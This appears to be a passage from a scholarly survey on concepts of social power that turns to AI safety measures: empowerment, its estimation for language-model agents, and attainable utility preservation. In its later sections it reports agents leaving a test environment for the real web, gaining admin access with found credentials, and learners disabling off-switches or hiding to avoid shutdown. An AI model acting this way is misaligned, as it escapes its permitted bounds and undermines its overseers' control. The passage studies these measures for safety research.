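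Morriss (2012), in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, agreed that our dependence on one another is important but denied that it changes the concept of power. He called it a *substantive* point about how the world is, not a *conceptual* one about what "power" means. Nearly everybody who eats depends on farmers, but "eating" doesn't mean consuming what a farmer has grown, and someone who lives on wild berries still eats. Similarly, most of anyone's power may depend on other people, but the concept of power is still that of an ability. We easily understand the claim that a castaway has the power to build a shelter.

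Morriss also wanted a narrower definition of power-over and a richer vocabulary for describing power between people. If changing someone's incentives to get an outcome were enough for power-over, anyone who paid a car dealer's asking price might count as having power over the dealer, which would make an ordinary customer sound like a highway robber. Morriss suggests that even a customer who haggles usually isn't much like a robber, because a professional dealer has a price below which he won't sell.

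Powers over people are also awkward to add up. Someone with £10,000 may be able to buy Bill's car or Carol's car but not both. We can easily describe her power-to by listing the combinations of purchases she could make. It is harder to say how much power she has over Bill, because what she can get him to do depends on whether she has already spent the money on Carol's car.

Pansardi replied that a relational interpretation best captures how social and political theorists use the word "power". She said she hadn't given a precise definition of power-over because she was comparing two families of definitions at a more abstract level.

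Pansardi and Morriss could both be largely right. Political theorists seldom write about castaways, so by "power" they may nearly always mean power that involves other people. That power can still be an ability. If so, Pansardi's argument supports a claim about which powers matter to political theory, and Morriss's supports a claim about what makes them powers. They disagree more about vocabulary, since Pansardi would drop "ableness" as a mere synonym for "power" and Morriss would keep it.

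*Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges the exchange inconclusive and proposes an intermediate position. It treats Morriss's power-to as the broader concept, which includes every instance of power-over, but attaches conditions to power-over that don't apply to power in general. One is that the person subject to it has to comply. Someone who gives in to a threat still chooses to, and could have refused and suffered the consequences. The article cites the French philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel, who said that the speaker whose words move others to act makes history, but that "the man spoken to" decides whether he will.

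Another condition is that B can realistically anticipate how A will behave. The article borrows an example from the sociologist Dennis Wrong, in which a man with paranoid delusions won't leave his house because he fears his neighbours will attack him. Nobody would say that the neighbours have power over him, even though his beliefs about them keep him indoors.

Neither condition is a problem for the first reduction, since a species normally has features that the rest of its genus lacks. Abizadeh's test can explain the paranoid man without an extra condition. If his neighbours wanted him to come out, he would still stay in, so they don't control whether he stays in. The compliance condition makes more of a difference. It implies that carrying someone out of a room isn't an exercise of power over her, because she doesn't decide anything. That may be a useful way to distinguish command from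 force, but it excludes much of what people fear from the powerful.

### Helpers, opponents and people affected

Abizadeh accepts that power-to is the basic notion and asks what form it takes in a society. His answer is a formula with four variables. Within a structural context c, an agent v has social power to the extent that

v can bring about outcomes O, with help from agents X and against opposition from agents Y.

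Abizadeh allows X or Y to be empty. Suppose a mayor wants to build a bridge. The outcome O is the finished bridge, X includes the engineers and the councillors who support her, Y includes the residents suing to stop it, and the context c includes the planning laws and the courts. If the law changed so that one objection could halt construction, the mayor might lose her power to build the bridge even though her supporters and opponents stayed the same.

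The formula also helps Abizadeh explain why so many people have thought that all social power is power-over. He traces the mistake at least as far back as the sociologist Max Weber, who took social power to involve a capacity to overcome resistance. If that were right, every case of social power would involve an actual or potential opponent, and it would be natural to say that whoever could prevail had power over that opponent.

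Abizadeh thinks this reasoning has two flaws. First, people can achieve things with one another's help, as Hannah Arendt emphasised, so social power doesn't always involve overcoming resistance. Second, someone can prevail despite another person's resistance without having power over him. A smuggler who lands her cargo while the coastguard searches the wrong bay succeeds despite the coastguard's efforts, but she needn't have determined anything the coastguard did. Power-over can also exist without resistance. Abizadeh describes a prophet so charismatic that her admirers anticipate her wishes and take joy in fulfilling them.

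Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's formula turns all agential power, the power that people exercise through intentional action, into social power. This could happen if both X and Y can be empty. A castaway who builds a shelter does it with the help of nobody and despite the resistance of nobody, so she seems to fit the formula even though her power to build it isn't social.

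Kolodny proposes replacing the opponents with *patients*, the people whom the exercise of power affects. On his account, V's social power with respect to O is V's capacity to bring about O with the help of X, thereby affecting patients Y. The definition no longer includes resistance. The mayor's patients would include the suing residents and also people who never objected to the bridge but will now have traffic outside their windows.

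The new formula works best if it allows the list of assistants to be empty but requires at least one patient. If both lists could be empty, the castaway would have social power again. If neither could be empty, a mugger working alone would have no social power over his victim, which can't be right.

Abizadeh doesn't answer the objection directly in his 2025 article, although he credits Kolodny with one of the article's examples. In it, a bumbling master treats his slave well whenever he means to treat her badly, and badly whenever he means to treat her well. Eventually he notices the pattern and starts aiming for the opposite of what he wants.

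Abizadeh could answer by appealing to his view that power is social when it consists in a relation between agents within a social-structural context, since the castaway isn't in one. This would exclude her through c, whatever happens to X and Y. But then, given his own point about boulders, lifting a boulder and governing a country both seem to be social powers. Kolodny can distinguish them, since a walker who lifts a boulder on an empty moor affects nobody.

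Neither definition of social power defines power-over, and neither author says that it does. Kolodny's patients include anyone the outcome affects. If the smoke from a man's bonfire spoils his neighbour's view, the neighbour is a patient, but the man hasn't determined what his neighbour does. To count as power over someone, social power would have to meet a further condition about how it affects that person.

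### A ruler, a boat crew and a locked door

Suppose a ruler orders forty villagers to repair a sea wall, and they obey. All the accounts count this as social power but describe it differently. On the first reduction, the villagers' work is an outcome the ruler can bring about. On the opposite reduction, her power over the villagers is the central case, and other social powers are less obvious versions of it. Dowding's definition of social power fits well if the ruler threatens to fine anyone who stays home. It fits less well if the villagers obey because they think she has a right to command them, since it isn't clear that an order changes the incentives of someone who acts from duty.

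In Abizadeh's formula, the villagers are assistants, because the ruler gets the wall repaired with their help. She also has power over them, which is consistent with Abizadeh's view that power-over and power-with can each ground the other. For example, a frail ruler may have power over any one villager only because the other thirty-nine would help her punish him. In Kolodny's terms, the villagers would presumably be both assistants and patients.

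The case becomes harder if the ruler never has to give the order. Abizadeh imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he would want and do it without being told. In one version he is old, bedridden and unable to punish anyone, and they serve him because they can't imagine doing anything else. Dowding's social power requires a deliberate act, so it doesn't cover this case. Abizadeh calls the godfather's power *elicitory* power, which an agent has independently of her intentional actions.

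He separates elicitory power from luck by asking whether the outcomes would change if the agent's preferences did. A resident whose taps reliably supply clean water benefits by luck, because the taps would still supply water if she came to prefer kombucha. The godfather has elicitory power because his henchmen would change their plans if he changed his mind about an assassination. This seems a better test of his power than whether he has issued any instructions. It also fits the first reduction, provided that "bringing about" an outcome includes getting it without acting.

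Suppose three volunteers lift a boat off a beach. Any two of them could lift it, but none could do it alone. When the other two lift, the boat moves with probability 1 whether or not the third does, so Dahl's subtraction gives zero for each volunteer's contribution. Yet the boat moves because of what the three of them do.

Abizadeh's article gives another case with the same structure, in which three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. He asks whether each assassin's push is a necessary part of some set of pushes that would have been enough. Each push is, because any two would have been enough together and neither would have been enough alone. Each assassin is therefore a partial cause and has some *power-with* the others, even though the car would have gone over without him.

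Abizadeh uses the case to argue against Dahl's requirement that A exercises power over B only if B would not otherwise have acted as he did. The same problem arises with power over people. Suppose any two of three owners can order a manager to close a factory, and all three do. No single owner made the difference, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them exercised any power over the manager.

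The boat crew is a serious problem for the view that all social power is power-over, because nobody on the beach seems to have power over anybody else. Pansardi could point out that the volunteers change one another's incentives. One volunteer can't move the boat alone, so the arrival of a second gives the first a reason to lift. But it seems a stretch to say that the second volunteer has power over the first merely because she turned up.

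The philosopher Amy Allen, quoted in Pansardi's article, defines power-with as the ability of a group to act together for ends they have agreed on. That describes the crew well. According to Parietti, Allen thought of power-over, power-to and power-with as features that one can distinguish within a single situation, rather than as rivals. Abizadeh's formula also covers the crew, with the other two volunteers as X and nobody as Y. He allows that people can also exercise power-with by coordinating their actions, strategically or not, without any joint intention.

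Kolodny's formula requires a patient, someone whom the lift affects. If the boat belongs to a fisherman who needs it for work, he is the patient. If the volunteers are moving their own boat on an empty beach, Kolodny would have to either count them as patients of their own joint action or deny that their power is social. The second answer isn't absurd, but it means people can cooperate without exercising social power.

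Finally, suppose that Ada locks Beth's door from the outside. She doesn't tell Beth to do anything, and she doesn't care how Beth spends the evening. Beth can read, cook or sleep, but she can't leave. In ordinary speech Ada clearly has power over Beth, yet the case is hard to fit under several of the definitions.

The simple form of the first reduction doesn't cover Ada locking the door if Beth didn't intend to go out, because Ada hasn't made Beth do anything. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* follows Allen in describing power-over as control that constrains people's choices "such that they act in ways they otherwise would not". The lock constrains Beth's choices, but it doesn't make her act differently. The compliance condition in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* isn't met either, because the lock works without Beth's cooperation.

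Abizadeh's formula can include the case if we list Beth under Y, since the lock would hold if she tried to get out. That requires us to treat her as a potential resister even if she is asleep. Kolodny's formula is simpler here, because Beth is a patient whether or not she would resist. But waking her by slamming the door would also affect her, and his formula doesn't distinguish that from locking her in.

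### Controlling what someone does and what she can do

The locked door is different because Ada controls what Beth *can* do without controlling what she *does*. Ada has some control over what Beth can do if a different choice by Ada would change Beth's options, and some control over what Beth does if it would change how Beth acts.

| Ada's choice | Changes what Beth can do? | Changes what Beth does? |
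|---|---|---|
| Lock the door or not, when Beth wants to stay in | Yes | No |
| Lock the door or not, when Beth wants to go out | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend a film or not, when Beth trusts her taste | No | Yes |

The last row assumes that Beth already knew about the film and could have watched it anyway. Abizadeh's prophet belongs in the same row. Whatever she does, her admirers could still walk away, but her wishes determine how they spend their days.

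Dahl's arithmetic measures control over what Beth does. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of going out this evening if the door is unlocked. She stays in with probability 1 if Ada locks it and 0.7 if Ada doesn't, so Ada's power over her staying in is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If Beth has flu and would certainly stay in, Ada's power falls to zero. If Beth has theatre tickets and is 90 per cent likely to go out, it rises to 0.9. The lock is equally strong in all three cases, and the figure changes only because Beth's wishes do.

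To measure Ada's control over what Beth *can* do, we have to ask what would happen if Beth tried to leave:

(chance that Beth gets out if she tries, door open) − (chance that Beth gets out if she tries, door locked) = 1 − 0 = 1.

This difference is 1 whether Beth has flu or theatre tickets. It depends on what would happen if she tried to leave, so a perfect record of her evening might not reveal it. If she has flu, a camera in her room could film the same evening whether the door was locked or open.

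Threats are harder to classify because each option remains available on its own. A traveller facing a highway robber can still keep his money or his life, but not both. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* mentions a concept of freedom from the philosopher Ian Carter, who counts the actions that are *compossible* for an agent, meaning that she could perform them all together. Keeping his money and continuing his journey were compossible for the traveller before the robber arrived. So the robber has changed what the traveller can do and, if the traveller hands over his purse, what he does.

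The first reduction needs only a small repair to accommodate all this:

A has power over B with respect to x if and only if A has the power to bring it about that B does x, or to determine whether B can do x.

"Beth can't leave" describes a state of affairs just as "Beth stays in" does, so it counts as an outcome under Morriss's definition. The repaired version covers adding options as well as removing them. If Beth's door has jammed and only Ada can open it, Ada also has power over whether Beth can leave, and Beth may welcome that power.

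Ada has this power even if she never locks the door, as long as she holds the key and could use it. Abizadeh makes a similar point about John Stuart Mill, to whom Victorian law gave arbitrary power over his wife. Mill deplored this power and may have refused to use it, but he couldn't get rid of it without a change in the law. His good intentions didn't reduce his power, because it was a matter of what he could have obtained if he had wanted to.

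### Why a species can disappear in a measure of its genus

The repaired version of the first reduction seems to hold in all three cases, but the opposite reduction fails in the case of the boat crew. So there is good reason to think that power over people is a kind of power to bring about outcomes. This doesn't by itself show that any good measure of power-to must also measure power-over.

That inference is mistaken, because a correct measure of a general category includes each subcategory without distinguishing it from the rest. Wages are a kind of income, for example, but we can't tell from a person's total income how much of it is wages. Someone who earns £30,000 from a job has the same total as someone who collects £30,000 in rent.

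A lighthouse keeper who can turn each of four lamps on or off can bring about 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. A prison governor who can lock or unlock each of four cells, each holding one prisoner, can also bring about 16. If we measured power by counting arrangements, the two would have equal scores, although only the governor controls whether anybody can leave a room. If the governor lost control of two cells and gained control of three lamps, her score would double to 32, while the number of prisoners she could lock in would fall by half. To find out how much of her score was power over people, we would have to know which of her switches locked occupied cells.

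## Empowerment counts the futures an agent can choose between

The lighthouse keeper with four lamps and the prison governor with four cells could each bring about 16 arrangements. Empowerment extends this kind of counting to agents whose actions may have uncertain results. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the states that follow. When each action has only one possible result, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so the keeper and the governor each have an empowerment of log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

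Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single way to measure how good a situation is for whoever is in it. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they thought each of these gives its holder more options. Players of the board game Othello had noticed that a player with more available moves is usually in a better position. But counting available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

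### From a table of probabilities to a number of bits

For an agent in a present state s, looking n steps ahead, the definition is

E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what its sensors register afterward, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(aⁿ) on action sequences.

To calculate empowerment, an analyst fixes the present state and the horizon n, then builds the channel, a table that gives the probability of each later state for every action sequence. The analyst then finds the mixture of sequences that maximizes the mutual information between the action sequence and the later state. That maximum is the empowerment of the present state.

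Suppose a robot stands at a crossroads where four corridors lead to four different rooms, and the horizon is one step. The corridor determines the room, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the room. It is largest when all four rooms are equally likely, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the corridors led to the same room, the robot would still have four actions, but the maximum would fall to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

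The heater dial lands on the wrong position one time in ten, so the empowerment is the channel capacity, 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits. A longer horizon doesn't raise this figure, because the dial's final position depends only on the last action. It might raise the robot's empowerment a great deal. If every room had four exits of its own, the robot could reach up to 16 places in two steps, which would give it 4 bits.

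The probabilities in the table must describe what the agent's actions *cause*. If someone carries an umbrella on wet mornings, her umbrella predicts rain, but carrying it doesn't affect the weather. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, therefore use the probabilities that would hold if somebody intervened to set the action, which rules out any common cause of the action and the outcome.

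Choosing actions equally often was best in both examples only because the actions were symmetrical. If aiming for off always worked but aiming for on worked half the time, an equal mixture would no longer be best. The standard method for finding the best mixture is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with an equal mixture and measures how much each action's results differ from those of the whole mixture. It then makes the actions with more distinctive results more likely, and repeats these steps until the mixture stops changing.

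| Round | Share of "off" and "on" | Distinctiveness of "off" | Distinctiveness of "on" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% and 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| After one update | 54% and 46% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| Limit | 60% and 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit the two actions are equally distinctive, so changing the mixture can't help any more. The empowerment is 0.322 bits.

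Calculating empowerment is easy with two actions but quickly becomes impractical with long sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a maze where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, so there are 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, or 3,125 for five steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. Moves in the maze never fail, so a program can count the squares within reach instead of listing the sequences, but this shortcut doesn't work when there is noise. When states vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm, sums over states also become integrals. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the usual method as too slow for a robot to use while operating.

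Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes several, including keeping only the action sequences that contribute most, sampling a few of the possible futures, and assuming the noise follows a bell curve. All of them require a model of how the environment responds, or enough experience to build one.

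### Choosing in advance and choosing along the way

Klyubin and colleagues use the *open-loop* version of empowerment, in which the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In the *closed-loop* version, the agent can observe the result of each action before choosing the next.

An agent can have much more empowerment if it can observe its surroundings before choosing an action. Suppose a hotel guest takes a lift that is equally likely to stop at either of two floors. On one floor, the left-hand door leads to the garden and the right-hand door to the street. On the other floor, the doors are reversed. If she has to choose a door before getting into the lift, she has an even chance of reaching the garden whichever she picks, so her empowerment over where she ends up is zero. If she can look around before choosing, she can reach either place with certainty, so her empowerment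 is 1 bit.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses *directed information* to calculate the closed-loop version, as Philippe Capdepuy proposed. Directed information measures how much the actions so far reveal about each new state, given the earlier states, and adds this up over all the steps. This gives the guest 0 bits for the floor, which she can't influence, and 1 bit for the place beyond the door.

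Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use directed information, but they count the whole sequence of states instead of just the last one. They note that their value is never lower than the open-loop value, because an agent that can observe its surroundings can still follow a fixed plan. In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. That seems doubtful for an agent browsing the web, which can hardly choose what to click on a page before seeing it.

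### Empowerment and the two fallacies

Empowerment avoids the exercise fallacy because the maximum covers everything the agent could do. Klyubin and colleagues write that it "quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does", and they describe an agent with "free will" that can pick any sequence of actions, whatever its habits. So a robot that always takes the north corridor still has 2 bits of empowerment at the crossroads.

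Empowerment also avoids the vehicle fallacy, because it depends on what the agent's resources let it bring about. A key adds nothing if the door is already open, nor does a duplicate of a key the agent already has. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no current plan to open a bottle, and they expect most people to say yes. But if the owner can't reach a bottle within the next few minutes, a calculation that looks only that far ahead would find that the corkscrew adds little empowerment.

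The original definition is also limited to outcomes the agent can *perceive*, a restriction Klyubin and colleagues chose deliberately. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this doesn't count as control under their definition if the patient never perceives any result.

An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows how much the choice of sensor matters. An agent moved around a grid with a sensor that gave one of 16 readings, roughly indicating the direction of a signal. An evolutionary search looked for the best set of moves at each of six starting places. Close to the signal, the agent reached 4 bits over four steps, the most that 16 readings allow. Farther out, it reached only 2.81 bits, or seven readings. With longer jumps, the score rose to 4 bits everywhere, but better movement could not raise it further because the sensor still had only 16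 readings.

This limit is strange for someone worried about a powerful AI. If a program could shut down a power station but would never receive any sign that it had done so, the measure would not count that ability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by using states of the world instead of the agent's sensations. This seems better for measuring power-to, but someone outside the agent then has to decide what a state includes.

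### Nearer to ableness than to ability

The score depends on the agent's present situation, so empowerment is closer to ableness than to ability. If someone burns the castaway's boat, she keeps her ability to sail, but her empowerment falls because she can no longer reach the places across the water. The calculation holds her circumstances fixed and leaves her choices open, as a measure of ableness should.

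How much empowerment the castaway has lost depends on the horizon. She can't reach any destination across the water in the next hour, but she might build another boat within a year, so a calculation with a longer horizon would include some of those destinations again. Salge and colleagues also describe an *average* empowerment, which weights the score in each state by how often that state occurs. This average is closer to ability, because a brief setback hardly changes it.

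Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows. Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to wire the heater dial normally or backwards. An analyst who checks the wiring each day calculates 0.53 bits every time. But an agent who doesn't know the wiring has an even chance of getting warmth wherever she sets the dial, so an analyst who averages the two wirings into one table calculates zero.

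Salge and colleagues show that ignoring the state in this way can never raise the score, and they propose intermediate versions for agents who know something about their situation. The choice resembles the dispute about the pivotal voter. The formula allows either table, but an analyst who thinks, like Dowding, that people lack ableness when they don't know their act would work should use the one that reflects the agent's ignorance.

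### Why trivial control counts in full

Since the formula contains no goals, an analyst can calculate an agent's empowerment without knowing what the agent wants. This helps when measuring an AI whose aims are hidden or likely to change. Leaving out goals also fits Abizadeh's idea that power is the capacity to obtain what one *might* want, at least when the result of each action is certain. In that case, an agent with 2 bits of empowerment can get whichever of four outcomes it comes to favour.

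A drawback of empowerment is that it counts every distinguishable difference equally. A decorator who can paint a wall in any of 16 colours has 4 bits of empowerment, while a doctor who can give or withhold the only dose of an antidote has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

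Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme case. A person has three steps and a board of seven switches that affect nothing she might want. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which gives her 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If instead the board is frozen and she can reach whichever of four goals she has, her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits, so by this measure she has more power with the useless switches.

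An agent can also have more empowerment with many unreliable options than with a few reliable ones. A switch with two settings that always work gives its operator 1 bit of empowerment. A machine with 16 buttons for 16 products gives about 1.95 bits, even if it delivers the right product only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise one of the others at random.

An analyst can remove some of these oddities by describing the world more coarsely. If the description of a state omits the seven switches, the score for flipping them falls to zero. But the analyst then has to decide which differences matter enough to record. Goals, which the formula leaves out, therefore affect the score through the choice of states, and two analysts who care about different things could give the same agent very different scores.

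### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking links or calling software tools. Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for the web, and the agent could type almost anything. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tries to estimate such agents' influence from records of their actions.

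They estimate *effective* empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, averaged over the states it visits. They call their method EELMA, and it has three main steps:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. Different wordings of the same situation should get similar lists.
2. Neural networks learn to pick out which later observation really followed from the current one, among others drawn from different runs. They do this once with the agent's action as a clue and once without it.
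3. The average difference between the two sets of scores, which reflects how much the action helps in predicting the future, is the estimate.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates on two text games small enough for direct calculation, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Across states, the rank correlation between the estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When a language model reworded the grid observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits when each wording was counted as a separate state.

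In these games the researchers could also calculate the true maximum. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the tower, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below it. Without step-by-step reasoning, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Across these variations, effective empowerment correlated strongly with the agents' average reward.

The results were more mixed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites with realistic tasks. Within three of the four types of site, empowerment rose with reward (rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94). On the shopping site the relationship was flat, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few data points. It was still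 higher than for any of the simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited.

The reward in these comparisons is also discounted, so an agent that takes longer gets less credit for finishing. That matters on the simulated Reddit site:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
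| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

Of these three, o3 completed the most tasks and had the lowest estimated empowerment. None completed more than about a sixth of the tasks on any site, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that usually succeed.

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the simulated Reddit site but had about as much estimated empowerment as o3. In 40 per cent of its runs, it left the simulated site for external pages, mostly on the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the resulting score as inflated, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict task success. The score is less clearly wrong as a measure of power, because an agent that can leave its test environment can reach more states, and a safety team would want to know that.

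Their customer-service tests produced a clearer failure. On airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen2.5 had both higher empowerment and higher reward. On retail tasks, where no version passed more than 7 per cent, the smaller versions had higher empowerment scores. They invented many invalid commands and got back many different error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence, the same error as in the example of the flash in the dark.

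The most useful result for monitoring came from a website where the agent had to find a username and password to reach the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored an average of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure is an approximation error, but the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the method could flag moments when an agent gains access to new resources, without anyone listing those moments beforehand.

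### What changes when the maximum is missing

Effective empowerment reintroduces a version of the exercise fallacy. The agent that always turns the dial towards warmth has a maximum empowerment of 0.53 bits but an effective empowerment of zero, because its action never varies. Likewise, an AI that knew an administrator's password but never used it would score no higher than one that behaved the same way without knowing it. Someone using this measure to look for power held in reserve could therefore miss it.

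This difference is easy to overlook. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, also use mutual information without the maximum, which they call effective empowerment. In their example, two agents are locked in separate rooms and one has a key. They say the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of Klyubin and colleagues' measure, which takes the maximum, if the horizon is long enough. But if the agent never uses the key, its actions have the same results as they would without one, so the key doesn't raise its effective empowerment.

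Effective empowerment also depends on which goals the researchers give the agent. An agent that always had the same goal and took the same action in each state would score zero, however competent it was. Song and colleagues avoid this by collecting runs with many different goals. The goals aren't inputs to the estimator, but they affect the score by making the agent's behaviour vary.

Varying the goals can also make an action look more influential than it is, because a goal can cause both an early action and a later result. Suppose an agent looking for shoes begins by typing itself a note about shoes, and an agent looking for cameras types one about cameras. The notes would predict which page each agent ends up on even if they had no effect. Records of ordinary behaviour can't fully separate prediction from influence, but researchers could test for influence by changing an agent's action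 partway through a run and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do, and that more options don't always make an agent more capable. In a salary negotiation, for example, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

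## Attainable utility and POWER score how well an agent could serve many goals

Empowerment counts a strong job offer and a poor one as one option each. Attainable utility and POWER also reflect how good the options are, because they measure how well an agent could do if it had a particular goal. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the optimal value of its current state under a reward function for that goal. For the agent at the heater dial, attainable utility is 9 for warmth and 9 for cold, even if she hates the cold and never aims for "off".

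AI safety researchers first used attainable utility as a quantity that agents should avoid changing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) addressed the problem that designers often give a system the wrong reward. In their example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair the equipment. The researchers therefore penalised agents for changing how well they could pursue *other* goals, since broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, including the intended one.

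### One step of attainable utility preservation

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), relies on *Q-values*. For a given goal, the Q-value of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally for the goal from then on. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each action a in state s, the program compares the Q-values with those for doing nothing, written ∅:

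penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals i.

It then divides the penalty by the total of the Q-values for doing nothing, so that the units don't matter, and subtracts the result from the task reward R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot delivering a part can take a short route that knocks over a tool rack, or go round the rack. With three auxiliary goals, its Q-values might be:

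| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Knock over the rack | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the tools | 10 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Charge the battery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Block the aisle | 4 | 5 | 3.9 |

Knocking over the rack changes the Q-values by a total of 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. The Q-values for doing nothing add up to 20, so the scaled penalty is 7 / 20 = 0.35. Going round changes them by 0.6, so its scaled penalty is 0.03. If the short route earns a reward of 1 and the longer one 0.9, an ordinary agent that compares only these rewards knocks over the rack. With λ = 0.67, the short route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.35 ≈ 0.77 and the longer one 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.03 ≈ 0.88, so the AUP agent goes round.

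The fallen rack makes it easier to block the aisle, and the penalty counts this gain as well as the losses. It counts gains because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the robot from hiding to avoid shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue almost any goal, so hiding from them would raise its Q-values.

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, which avoids problems with two other comparisons. Comparing each state with the starting state would penalise the robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. Comparing each state with a world in which the robot had never acted could encourage it to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

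### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each designed around one kind of side effect. The agents used 30 random auxiliary reward functions.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | AUP | AUP penalising losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing human | Fails | Passes | Passes |
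| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step ahead, which made the penalty for disabling the switch too small.

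Random goals worked surprisingly well. In the crate world, five were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate, even though a random reward function is very unlikely to resemble that aim. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live, die and spread depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

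SafeLife has billions of states, so learning Q-values for a reward chosen at random for each state would have been impractical. The researchers instead trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each image of the game into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They spent a million steps learning its Q-values before training the agent on its task. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

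| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, had fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

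The SafeLife results have important limits. The researchers evaluated the agents on their training levels, and performance depended on the choice of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked poorly, which surprised the researchers because more had helped in the gridworlds. If λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

These were small agents in games, so the results provide little evidence about today's systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* combined AUP with the theory of POWER in 2022. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Using other scores could help with systems whose optimal Q-values nobody can calculate, but the resulting penalty may have nothing to do with power.

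### The AI's own attainable utility

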